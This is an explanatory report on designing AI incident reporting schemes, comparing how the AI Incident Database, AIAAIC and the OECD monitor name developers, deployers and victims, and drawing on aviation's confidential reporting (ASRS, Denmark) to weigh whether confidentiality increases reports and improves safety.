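# Confidential or named: how AI failures are reported and what the records can teach

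## Who appears in a record of an AI failure, and who can be left out?

AI incident reporting means telling a regulator, a safety body or a public database that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers were reporting harms and near misses long before people worried about AI, and many proposals for AI borrow from their systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine such industries in the United States. The designers of a scheme must decide whose names go into the record and who may read them. These choices affect whether the public learns where an AI system failed, only an authority does, or no one outside the organization does.

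The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. A company that builds a tool for its own staff is both. The reporter is the person or organisation that files the report, and need not belong to the deployer. American health law uses "provider" for hospitals and doctors, but here a hospital that buys an AI tool is a deployer.

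### From a dropped appointment to a published record

In an invented case, a hospital buys a scheduling assistant from a software company. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. The software company rents the model from another firm. Patients message the assistant to book or move appointments. After an update, it begins to confirm new times without saving them to the hospital's calendar. A patient arrives for a scan, finds that the appointment was never saved, and waits six weeks for the next slot. A front-desk clerk who has now seen this three times in a week fills in an internal safety report. The hospital's quality staff check the logs, find forty lost bookings and call the software company.

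So far the record exists only inside the hospital, and it may stay there. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, a leading accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), counts scheduling tools as health AI, alongside diagnostic tools. It recommends that hospitals log AI failures in their existing patient safety systems, then share them voluntarily through an independent organisation. In our case, that organisation would remove whatever could identify the patient or the hospital, compare the account with similar ones and circulate a warning to check, after an update, that the times an assistant confirms are really in the calendar.

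Five parties are involved in this case, and the people who handle the record can keep or remove each one separately. The patient is the person harmed. The clerk is the reporter inside the hospital, but when the hospital writes to the outside body, the hospital becomes the reporter and the clerk may be left out entirely. The hospital is also the deployer, and the software company is the provider. The fifth party is the model, which has a version number and its own developer. There may be several models to name. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can contain more than one model or even other AI systems.

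Report forms differ in how precisely they identify the technology. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Commission's form focuses on identifying the exact product by its entry in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version. The framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts more weight on the setting the system was running in and how independently it acted. For the scheduling assistant, the Commission's form would direct attention to the faulty update, while the OECD's would draw out that nobody was checking the calendar.

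Older reporting schemes decided separately whether to name each party involved. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine's report on medical error, draws on interviews with officials in 13 US states that ran reporting systems for hospitals and other health facilities. The states never released patients' identities and rarely released those of doctors and nurses, but their policies on hospitals differed. Florida law barred the release of anything that identified a hospital, so the state published only a statewide summary. New York planned to publish how many reports each hospital had filed but nothing about any single report. Records can also leave out the product involved. Staff at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is funded by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, deleted the make and model of the aircraft from every record until 1995 and have kept them since.

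### Four degrees of identification

A named report publicly identifies the organisation the failure concerns. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the identities but does not publish them. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who filed it. To de-identify a record, somebody removes the names and other identifying details before sharing it. For example, "the only children's hospital in the county" identifies a hospital as surely as its name does.

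Wei and Heim sort reports into open, confidential and anonymous, and treat "de-identified" as another word for anonymous. The two terms are worth separating because they differ in what the recipient can still find out, as ASRS shows. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which runs the scheme on the FAA's behalf and has no power to punish them. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an earlier version of the rules, each form had a tear-off strip with the reporter's details, which NASA staff could use to contact the reporter if the account was unclear. They then stamped the strip and sent it back as a receipt, and the report went into the database without a name. Such a report is confidential when it arrives and de-identified when it is stored, but it is never anonymous. If it had been, NASA staff could not have contacted the reporter. Wei and Heim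 list this among the drawbacks of anonymous reports, which may also be less reliable and can be difficult or impossible to follow up.

Confidentiality also has limits that a reporter ought to know before filing. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA may not tell it. But confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. If somebody reports one to ASRS, NASA passes the report to the responsible agency with the names included.

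Since the degrees apply to each party separately, a single record can mix them. The clerk might report anonymously to her own hospital. The hospital might be identified only to the safety organisation, while the warning that goes out names the scheduling product and its version. Labelling the whole record "anonymous" or "public" would leave out these important differences.

### Protecting the clerk is not protecting the hospital

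The clerk has reason to fear her manager, while the hospital worries about lawsuits, regulators and patients going elsewhere. A rule that addresses one party's fears may do nothing about the other's.

US patient safety law distinguishes between the health provider, the patient and the person who reports. Under the U.S. Code (2010), a safety document counts as identifiable if it reveals the hospital or other provider, contains a patient's identifiable health information, or reveals the individual who reported. A hospital may not take adverse employment action against someone for reporting in good faith to a patient safety organisation, a body that collects such reports in confidence. Separately, the hospital's accreditor may not act against it for taking part in good faith. A legislature could repeal the hospital's protection, and even publish its name, while still protecting the job of the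 person who reported. A system could also hide the hospital's name from the public but let everyone in management know who made the report.

Writing about AI often fails to separate the reporter's anonymity from the deployer's. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a proposal for Indian telecoms regulation, would protect the identities of "individuals or organizations submitting reports" to shield them from retaliation and reputational damage, although retaliation mainly affects employees and reputational damage mainly affects companies. Other papers consider only the reporter's anonymity. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which compares the forms now available for reporting AI flaws and incidents, includes a criterion for whether reporters may withhold their identity. Wei and Heim's category of anonymity also covers only reporters, and 21 of the 30 articles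 on AI incident reporting that they coded did not discuss it.

Part of the confusion is innocent, because a hospital that files the report itself is both reporter and deployer, so hiding one hides the other. ASRS, the most admired model, adds to the confusion because it shields everybody. The FAA describes the scheme as protecting the reporter and all other parties to the event, and NASA (2021) lists companies as well as persons among the identities it removes. The "blinded" reports in the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance likewise conceal both the patient and the organisation. Anyone who cites aviation in support of anonymous reporting is therefore citing a scheme that also hides the airline, perhaps without meaning to argue for that. Evidence that staff fear reprisals supports hiding the clerk, but it supports hiding the hospital only where naming the hospital would expose her, as it might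 in a clinic with one receptionist.

### Harm, near misses and exposure

What gets into a record depends on what counts as an incident. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses.

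If the patient's scan slips by six weeks and a tumour grows in the meantime, the failure is an incident. It is a near miss if the clerk compares the messages with the calendar one evening, spots the missing entry and restores it in time. The software fault and the lesson for the next hospital are the same in both cases. The border is also less clear than it looks. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health and financial loss as harm to property, so a badly frightened patient, or a scanner standing idle for an hour, might be enough to make an incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so this hospital's failures could count as either one incident or forty.

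Definitions of "incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, accepts "near harm" as well as harm, and Wei and Heim use "incident" for both. The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. Below, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, except where a law or database defines these terms differently.

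If only events that caused actual harm count as incidents, most of what goes wrong can be left out of the record. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, and nobody knows whether AI failures divide in the same way. Finding out would require routine collection of near misses, which Sidhu and colleagues note AI does not yet have on any wide scale.

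Even a complete list of failures would not show how dangerous a system is, because it would leave out exposure, meaning how much people use the system. If a record lists only forty lost bookings, readers can't tell whether they were lost out of 400, which would be a disaster for the hospital, or out of 400,000, which is one in ten thousand.

Missing reports are a separate problem, because they distort the count used to calculate any rate. According to the Institute of Medicine, Colorado's hospital reporting programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. Under-reporting affected all such programmes, especially new ones, so the increase doesn't show that the state's hospitals had become that much more dangerous. For the same reason, the FAA advises against inferring trends from ASRS reports, though it considers them very useful for finding hazards.

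### Learning and accountability

People want these records to support both learning and accountability. Learning means changing products and habits so that the failure does not happen again. Accountability means holding someone responsible for the harm, through penalties, orders to put things right or public exposure. The Institute of Medicine saw no contradiction between the two in principle but found them hard to serve together in practice. Wei and Heim report that few schemes attempt both, because the two aims tend to call for opposite designs. For example, when reporting is voluntary, many hospitals will not report to an agency that can fine them.

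Those who put learning first argue that the people closest to a failure know things no outsider could discover, and will share what they know only if doing so does not hurt them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that some schemes accept anonymised or confidential accounts to encourage reporting. On this view, other hospitals need to know how the bookings vanished so they can check their own calendars, but they don't need to know where it happened first.

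Those who put accountability first respond that an organisation has less reason to pay for prevention if its failures can stay hidden, and that patients are entitled to know where they were put at risk. When records include names, an outsider can also see that the hospital that lost forty bookings this spring lost thirty the spring before.

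## What do the public records of AI failures contain, and whom do they name?

Anyone can look up AI failures in three large public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). All three cover only failures that have already become public, mostly through the news. The hospital that lost forty bookings would not appear in any of them unless, say, a patient talked to a newspaper or a regulator published its findings.

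### How a failure becomes an entry

Anyone may send the AIID a published source, and an editor then decides whether it describes an incident. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editor looks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or a credible near miss. The harm must also be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. If weak access controls expose staff data that a company was collecting to train an AI, the leak fails this test.

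In the AIID, a "report" is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. Editors attach every report about an event to one numbered incident, so ten articles about the same crash count as one incident. They prefer to base the entry on a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure, followed by independent journalism. They accept a first-hand social media post when there is no other direct evidence. Editors check that the sources support the date, the harm and the AI's role, but they do not investigate the event themselves.

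The database's rules on near misses would exclude many failures that an organisation's own checks catch, even if somebody published them. Editors count a near miss if a robot lurches about until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. They include an invented legal citation once a lawyer files it in court, but not if a colleague catches it in a private draft.

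The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The numbering has since reached at least 1783, the number of an entry on the database's *Chatbot developers* page.

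The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now a public spreadsheet. Anyone can make submissions, which staff and volunteers review before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted 905 incidents there in May 2024, when the AIID had 657. Only premium members could see the data on harms.

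The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software compiles the AIM. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and passes on the groups that touch on AI. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles and compares the event with the ten most similar entries to catch duplicates. The OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims.

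In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,000 entries, more than ten times as many as the AIID. The total includes hazards as well as failures, so it does not show that the monitor had found ten times as many failures. The models also apply the term "hazard" broadly. One entry that week was about a new Israeli cruise missile, and entries from a few days earlier covered Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany. Some entries are duplicates, such as two dated 12 November about suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korea's tax accountant exam.

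### Whom the collections name

The AIID has separate fields for the developer, the deployer, the people or things harmed, and the system. Its "developer" is close to what this report calls the provider. Its "deployer" is broader than the term used so far, because it also covers individual users and criminals, such as a fraudster who clones a voice.

Both field labels begin with "alleged". Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when the claim comes from a lawsuit or a press account. If a company admits the event, or a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editors state it directly. If a case settles without an admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. Atherton and McGregor warn that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical fault.

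When nobody knows who the deployer was, editors enter a class of actor, such as "scammers", or leave the field blank. The current rules discourage the tag "Unknown", although some older entries still have it. Editors also may not guess, for example by listing OpenAI as the developer just because its products are popular or the output looks like theirs, so an entry can identify one party but not another. AI Incident Database editors named Deloitte in the title of Incident 1193, about a report for the Australian government with allegedly AI-generated citations, but linked the entry to an unknown language-model developer.

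The AIID gives the people harmed more protection than it gives companies. It tells editors to prefer a description such as "elderly scam victims" to a private person's name when the name adds nothing to the account. It therefore names companies freely but private victims sparingly, whereas ASRS names neither.

AIAAIC also has columns for the developer and the deployer. An earlier comparison of incident records, *Why We Need to Know More*, found only one AIAAIC column for responsible parties, headed "Operator(s)". By 2024 AIAAIC also recorded the country, sector, technology and purpose, none of which had its own field in the AIID. AIAAIC's headlines can state accusations more bluntly. Two of the 2024 entries that Agarwal and Nene sampled, "OpenAI scrapes YouTube to train GPT-4" and "Adobe trained Firefly AI model on competitor images", don't include the word "allegedly".

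AIAAIC and the AIID can both protect a whistleblower while naming the employer. AIAAIC requires the submitter's real name on its *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form but promises to keep it strictly confidential. The AIID accepts submissions without a public name, and 96 of its first 657 incidents came from submitters listed as anonymous.

AIM entries list the country, industry, affected groups, type of harm and how independently the system acted, but they show no field for the developer or deployer. A company's name appears only if it is in the title or summary, so readers cannot reliably count entries by deployer. The software writes the summary when it creates the entry and adds articles for only four days after the event, so if a journalist identifies the deployer three weeks later, that article may become a separate entry. AIID editors, by contrast,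 can add a name to an existing entry later.

### Two entries, with and without a deployer

Incident 10 in the AI Incident Database, dated August 2014, names Starbucks as the deployer of scheduling software made by Kronos. Managers' use of the software allegedly left Starbucks employees with unstable hours and finances. The entry has nine reports attached, and readers can check whether either company appears in other incidents.

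The short summary omits how many employees were affected and which version of the software was running. It attributes the problems to both the algorithm and the way managers used it, without separating the two. It also gives no measure of exposure, such as the number of shifts the software scheduled, so readers cannot tell from the naming of Starbucks whether it did worse than other Kronos customers. The entry is still unusually useful for one about a tool that a company used on its own staff.

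Incident 1197, on the AI Incident Database's *Unknown actor* page, has no named deployer. In April 2025, four fire trucks went out to a supposed truck fire in Manila after somebody alerted firefighters with a photograph that was later said to be AI-generated. Another fire service can learn from this that a convincing photo does not prove there is a fire, without knowing who sent it. But a reader cannot tell whether the sender meant to deceive, which image generator made the picture, or whether the same person had done it before. The word "purportedly" in the summary also leaves doubt about whether AI was involved.

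The name missing from the Manila case may well belong to a private person. An AIM entry from November 2026 is closer to a case in which a company's identity is hidden. It describes an SHL survey in which 19.1% of US workers who had been replaced by AI were later asked to return because the systems had not performed as expected. The entry gives a percentage, which the Starbucks entry lacks, but it names no employer or AI product, so readers cannot trace a single case or warn other customers of the same product.

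The AIID's editors would probably not accept the survey as an incident, because they classify a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", which they keep separate from incidents. They can accept an event with an unknown deployer, as they did with the Manila case, but they must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. Hiding a company's identity often means hiding those details too, so the requirement probably biases the collection towards failures whose deployers are known.

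### Which failures reach the news

A failure usually enters one of these collections only after somebody outside the organisation notices it and a journalist thinks it worth a story. A calendar error in a hospital's back office is therefore less likely to be recorded than a crash in the street, especially if patients assume they misread the message. Atherton and McGregor expect the collections to over-represent prominent companies, spectacular events, wealthy countries and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harms from inside private organisations or from ordinary administration.

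Agarwal and Nene's counts fit that description. Among the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024, the most frequent deployers were Tesla with 39, Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. Amazon, OpenAI and the self-driving company Cruise together had another 53. The *Guardian* supplied more of the reports attached to the incidents than any other outlet. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents were tagged to the United States alone. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up the largest sector, at 21%, while banking and financial services made up only 4%.

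These figures cannot show how large the bias is. Facebook and Google have billions of users, so they would have many failures even if journalists covered every company equally. A bank's low count could mean few failures, few customers who noticed them or few reporters who cared. The AIID was also shaped by what four named people read and searched for, because they had submitted about half of its incidents.

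News coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AIID incident reports rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Abraham and colleagues point out that more use or fuller reporting could explain such a rise. According to the AIM's front page, incidents seem to get more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

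### What researchers have learned from the records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to measure what the news misses. Companies that test them on California's roads must report every collision within ten days and also report how far their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID, using 75 self-driving incidents that had drawn 565 media reports between 2014 and early 2025. From January 2019 on, the AIID had at most four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

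The monthly news-based and official series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to incidents that were rare and well controlled. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

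This is strong evidence against using news counts to track risk, though perhaps slightly weaker than it looks. The AIID series seems to include Tesla crashes and events outside California, which the state's figures for driverless testing would not include, so some of the mismatch may come from comparing different sets of cars. Mileage also mattered. The number of AIID incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, although that decline could have been chance.

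This statistical work required knowing only that a car was self-driving, but the next step required company names. To see what an expert could learn from the AIID without the official data, the researchers excluded Tesla incidents, because a human was supposed to be supervising those cars. They read the remaining reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and its exit after a 2023 incident. Without the names, they could hardly have linked the incidents to the growth and closure of particular fleets. But they already knew the industry's history, and they concede that the method detected changes in the number of cars on the road rather than in how safe each car was.

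The same paper examined 296 deepfake incidents, which involve fake but realistic images, video or audio. The researchers adjusted the monthly counts for public interest, using Google searches, and for the availability of tools, using the popularity of eight code repositories. The adjusted level rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw count did not surge until 2023. The result did not depend on knowing who made the deepfakes, and it held when the researchers changed the model's settings. But there is no official count to check it against, so the adjusted level may still reflect changes in reporting more than changes in harm.

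The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also required no names. It sorted AIM coverage into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and found that some took a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. Because these shares measure media attention, a theme's share can shrink while the number of people harmed goes up.

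Studies of responsibility need to know more about the parties, but not always their names. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) used 202 privacy and ethics cases from AIAAIC to build categories for the causes, the responsible parties, the impacts and the sources that brought each case to light. A party's role, such as developer or government deployer, can be enough for this kind of classification. The sample mixed confirmed harms with cases that were under investigation or had only attracted public criticism, so some of the "responsible" parties may only have been accused.

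In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka used 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 reports to study what happens after a failure. They accept that the database has fallen short of its original mission, but argue that it can instead show how developers, deployers, victims and lawmakers respond. They combined statistics with close reading and concentrated on incidents that editors had tagged as having a public response. Under the AIID's current rules, a public response means a concrete step, such as a fine, a refund or the suspension of a system. Such research depends heavily on identities, because a researcher has to match each response to the party that made it. It is also skewed towards named companies, since an unnamed company has little reason to apologise in public.

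Rankings of companies depend especially on names, and many are missing. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which analyses AIID entries, lists OpenAI and Meta as the developers with the most incidents, but the developer is unknown in almost half of all cases. If most of the unidentified systems came from smaller firms, the ranking would exaggerate the big companies' share of incidents. Counting "unknown" tags also understates how often the deployer's name is missing. Agarwal and Nene found the tag in only 23 of 657 incidents, but that figure excludes entries where editors wrote a class such as "scammers" instead. As editors replace the remaining "Unknown" tags with classes or blanks, researchers will have to search for those as well.

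## Does a promise of confidentiality bring in more reports and make things safer?

Public collections of AI failures depend on somebody outside the organisation noticing them. Confidential schemes try to collect reports of failures that only the people involved know about. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard argued for such schemes using the example of aviation, where he directed ASRS, NASA's confidential scheme, from 1980 to 1996. Investigators have few accidents to study. The crew may be dead, and survivors who admit a mistake may face ruinous lawsuits. Near misses are far more common, the crew is alive, and usually nobody has grounds to sue. The pilots can explain why they acted as they did, which investigators can rarely learn from wreckage, and most will do so if nobody can use the explanation against them.

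On this argument, compulsion works less well than trust, because an airline can force a pilot to fill in a form but can't force him to describe how he misread the chart. Even if the argument is right about people's willingness to talk, more reports make people safer only if somebody reads them and fixes the problems they describe.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared the crew for the approach without giving them an altitude. The captain took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, although he had noticed the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the route. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia at about 1,675 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

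The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier and landed safely. That airline had recently begun to let its pilots report hazards without giving their names and had promised not to punish them, and the crew reported what had happened. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and asked several of its other pilots to interpret the chart, which they all did correctly. It decided it did not need to make recommendations to the FAA, and warned only its own crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

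The NTSB's account refers to the company only as "an air carrier". More than twenty years later, *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), in NASA's safety newsletter CALLBACK, identified it as United Airlines and described the crash as the event that led to ASRS. According to the newsletter, aviation at the time had no generally accepted way to spread such a warning quickly.

The history supports confidential reporting, but less simply than the newsletter suggests. A promise of protection brought in United's report, and witnesses told the NTSB that other people had kept quiet about hazards for fear of punishment. But the FAA had already received warnings from organisations that did not need confidentiality. The US Air Force had questioned the approach procedures in 1967, and TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that the confusion over clearances was potentially disastrous. The FAA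 issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December, then cancelled it six months later. A national scheme could have carried United's warning to TWA's pilots, but the FAA might not have acted on one more report.

### How ASRS handles a report

The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who filed them. Many in aviation were still wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

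Anyone may file a report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lists dispatchers and drone operators among the intended users, and lets organisations send copies of reports from their internal systems. Pilots have tended to send most of the reports. Of the 2,568 received in March 1996, airline pilots sent 1,815 and controllers sent 83.

A reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. Second, the FAA waives certain penalties if it learns about the violation in some other way, for example from a controller. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if

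- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

NASA returns a stamped strip to the pilot as proof of filing. The original waiver was broader, but the FAA narrowed it in 1979 after a dispute with the industry. Reynard believed that the broader waiver would eventually have ended the scheme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without any waiver, but not without the ban on using the reports themselves.

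Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes a report he filed himself in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter controlled airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He flew through a corner of it. Radar could have shown where his aircraft went, but not why he believed he was allowed there.

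Reynard described how ASRS handled a report in the 1990s. A lawyer read it first to pick out the accidents and crimes that the scheme does not protect. Specialists in flying or air traffic control then studied the rest, telephoned the reporter if necessary and removed the names. They recorded what had gone wrong and what had prevented an accident, but were not allowed to check the account with anyone else. ASRS therefore collected detailed testimony about why people made mistakes, but did not establish whether each account was true.

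Staff reported urgent hazards to whoever might be able to fix them. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, they issued 130 alert bulletins in the first quarter of operation and received responses to 108 of them. Two alerts from 1996 concerned confusing taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport and a faulty autopilot component in a Boeing 747. Staff also published lessons in the newsletter and put reports into a database that outsiders can search.

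NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the number of reports since 1976 at more than 2 million, but less than 20% of submissions enter the ASRS database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. So a researcher who finds twelve accounts of a hazard there cannot conclude that only twelve people reported it.

### Do more people report?

Denmark tried public and then confidential aviation safety reporting within five years. In 1997, freedom of information law required its aviation authority to release the contents of safety reports. Christensen (2007), describing the reaction from inside the authority in *Learning from Incidents*, wrote that aircraft operators objected and the accident investigators stopped sharing supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

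The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports now had to report, and could be fined if they didn't. Those who reported within 72 hours were safe from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, only the incident investigators would normally know who had filed a report. The law also exempted the reports from freedom of information requests, and the authority published only anonymised annual summaries.

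Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. Controllers' willingness to report changed much less than this 65-fold rise suggests, because the new rules covered many kinds of event that they had not previously reported, including small deviations and equipment failures. The earlier 15 reports were all of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Reports of those rose about threefold, to between 40 and 50. Among pilots, reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

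Even the threefold rise cannot be attributed to confidentiality alone, because reporting became compulsory at the same time. Naviair also set up a new investigation department, introduced electronic forms and briefed its controllers extensively. No comparison group of controllers got the new forms and the legal duty without confidentiality. The 1997 drop is easier to attribute to a single cause, since it followed forced disclosure rather than a package of reforms. But Christensen compares only two years, so some of the drop might have been ordinary variation.

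Reports also fell in the Netherlands, but because of a prosecution rather than the public disclosure that Danish operators had objected to. In 1998 the crew of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon wrote in *FlightGlobal* that controllers' reports then fell by 50%. A scheme that keeps names out of the newspapers may therefore still get few reports if the people who report can be prosecuted.

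Dekker and Laursen go further, saying that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports. Their evidence is narrower than that suggests, because one of the two works they cite as examples is by Naviair's head of incident investigation and so draws on the Danish reform again.

American air traffic controllers could already report to ASRS in confidence when the FAA introduced a separate voluntary scheme for them, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. Rosenkrans (2012) found that the new programme attracted far more reports than controllers had previously filed, and ASRS officials considered the reports more candid and detailed. Confidentiality was not new to controllers, so something else about the programme must have mattered too.

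The US railway regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme modelled on ASRS and had NASA run it, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. NASA's reputation and the promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

Fear is also only one reason people don't report failures. According to Christensen, they must first recognise that something has gone wrong, then see some value in reporting it, know that the reporting system exists and find it easy to use. A promise of confidentiality won't produce a report from a hospital clerk who has not noticed that the scheduling assistant is losing appointments.

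Health care illustrates both problems. American law already protects hospital staff who report to patient safety organisations, but Wei and Heim cite research in which fear of identification persists even when reports are anonymous. A law that requires organisations to pass identifiable reports to the government can also discourage internal reporting. A hospital clerk who is promised complete confidentiality might still not report a problem because she expects the government to receive her name.

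Protecting staff would still leave some incidents unreported. Wei and Heim also cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports were the most useful for finding new incidents, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers helped too. A patient who arrives for a scan may be the first to learn that her booking has disappeared, and a scheme that accepts reports only from hospitals may never receive her account.

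Sources also disagree about whether confidential reporting should be compulsory. Reynard expected compulsory reports to be more numerous but superficial, and volunteers to explain more. Denmark's authorities judged their compulsory system a clear improvement on the voluntary one it replaced. Both views may be right, because a legal duty can increase the number of reports while immunity makes people more willing to report honestly. The published Danish counts do not show how much reporters explained.

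### Does harm fall?

Reynard conceded that nobody can document an accident that did not happen, but he thought it reasonable to conclude that ASRS had saved lives, given how many people used its alerts and research. CALLBACK asserted in 1996 that the scheme had saved lives "without any doubt". Alerts and replies show that information reached people who could act on it, but researchers cannot estimate how many accidents this prevented without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

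Denmark comes closer to connecting reports with a decline in danger. Its authority noticed many reports that suggested a risk of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The problem mainly concerned leisure flying and was concentrated at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. In autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign aimed at flying clubs, flight schools, operators and managers. Christensen gives the number of incursions in private aviation for each year:

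| Year | Runway incursions in Danish private aviation |
|---|---:|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The campaign may have raised the 2003 figure by teaching pilots to recognise and report incursions. The later decline could mean that pilots made fewer mistakes, or that they gradually stopped reporting them. A general collapse in reporting is unlikely, because reports of all kinds to the authority averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, slightly more than the 3,617 in 2002. But private pilots may have behaved differently from everyone else, and without the number of private flights, nobody can calculate an incursion rate.

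These were also near misses rather than injuries or deaths. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that fewer near misses can lead to fewer harmful events, so the decline is encouraging. It is reasonable evidence that the authority found a specific hazard and helped reduce it, but much weaker evidence that confidentiality made Danish aviation as a whole safer.

The European Union adopted the same combination of compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting in Directive 2003/42/EC, since replaced by Regulation 376/2014. The directive also required member states to exchange information from their national databases. Figures from Belgium, where these rules apply, show how difficult it is to judge safety from reports. The air traffic company Skeyes had 20 times as many reports of safety-related incidents as 15 years earlier, but no serious incidents, according to newmobility.news' *One million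 flights, zero serious incidents in Belgian skies* (2026).

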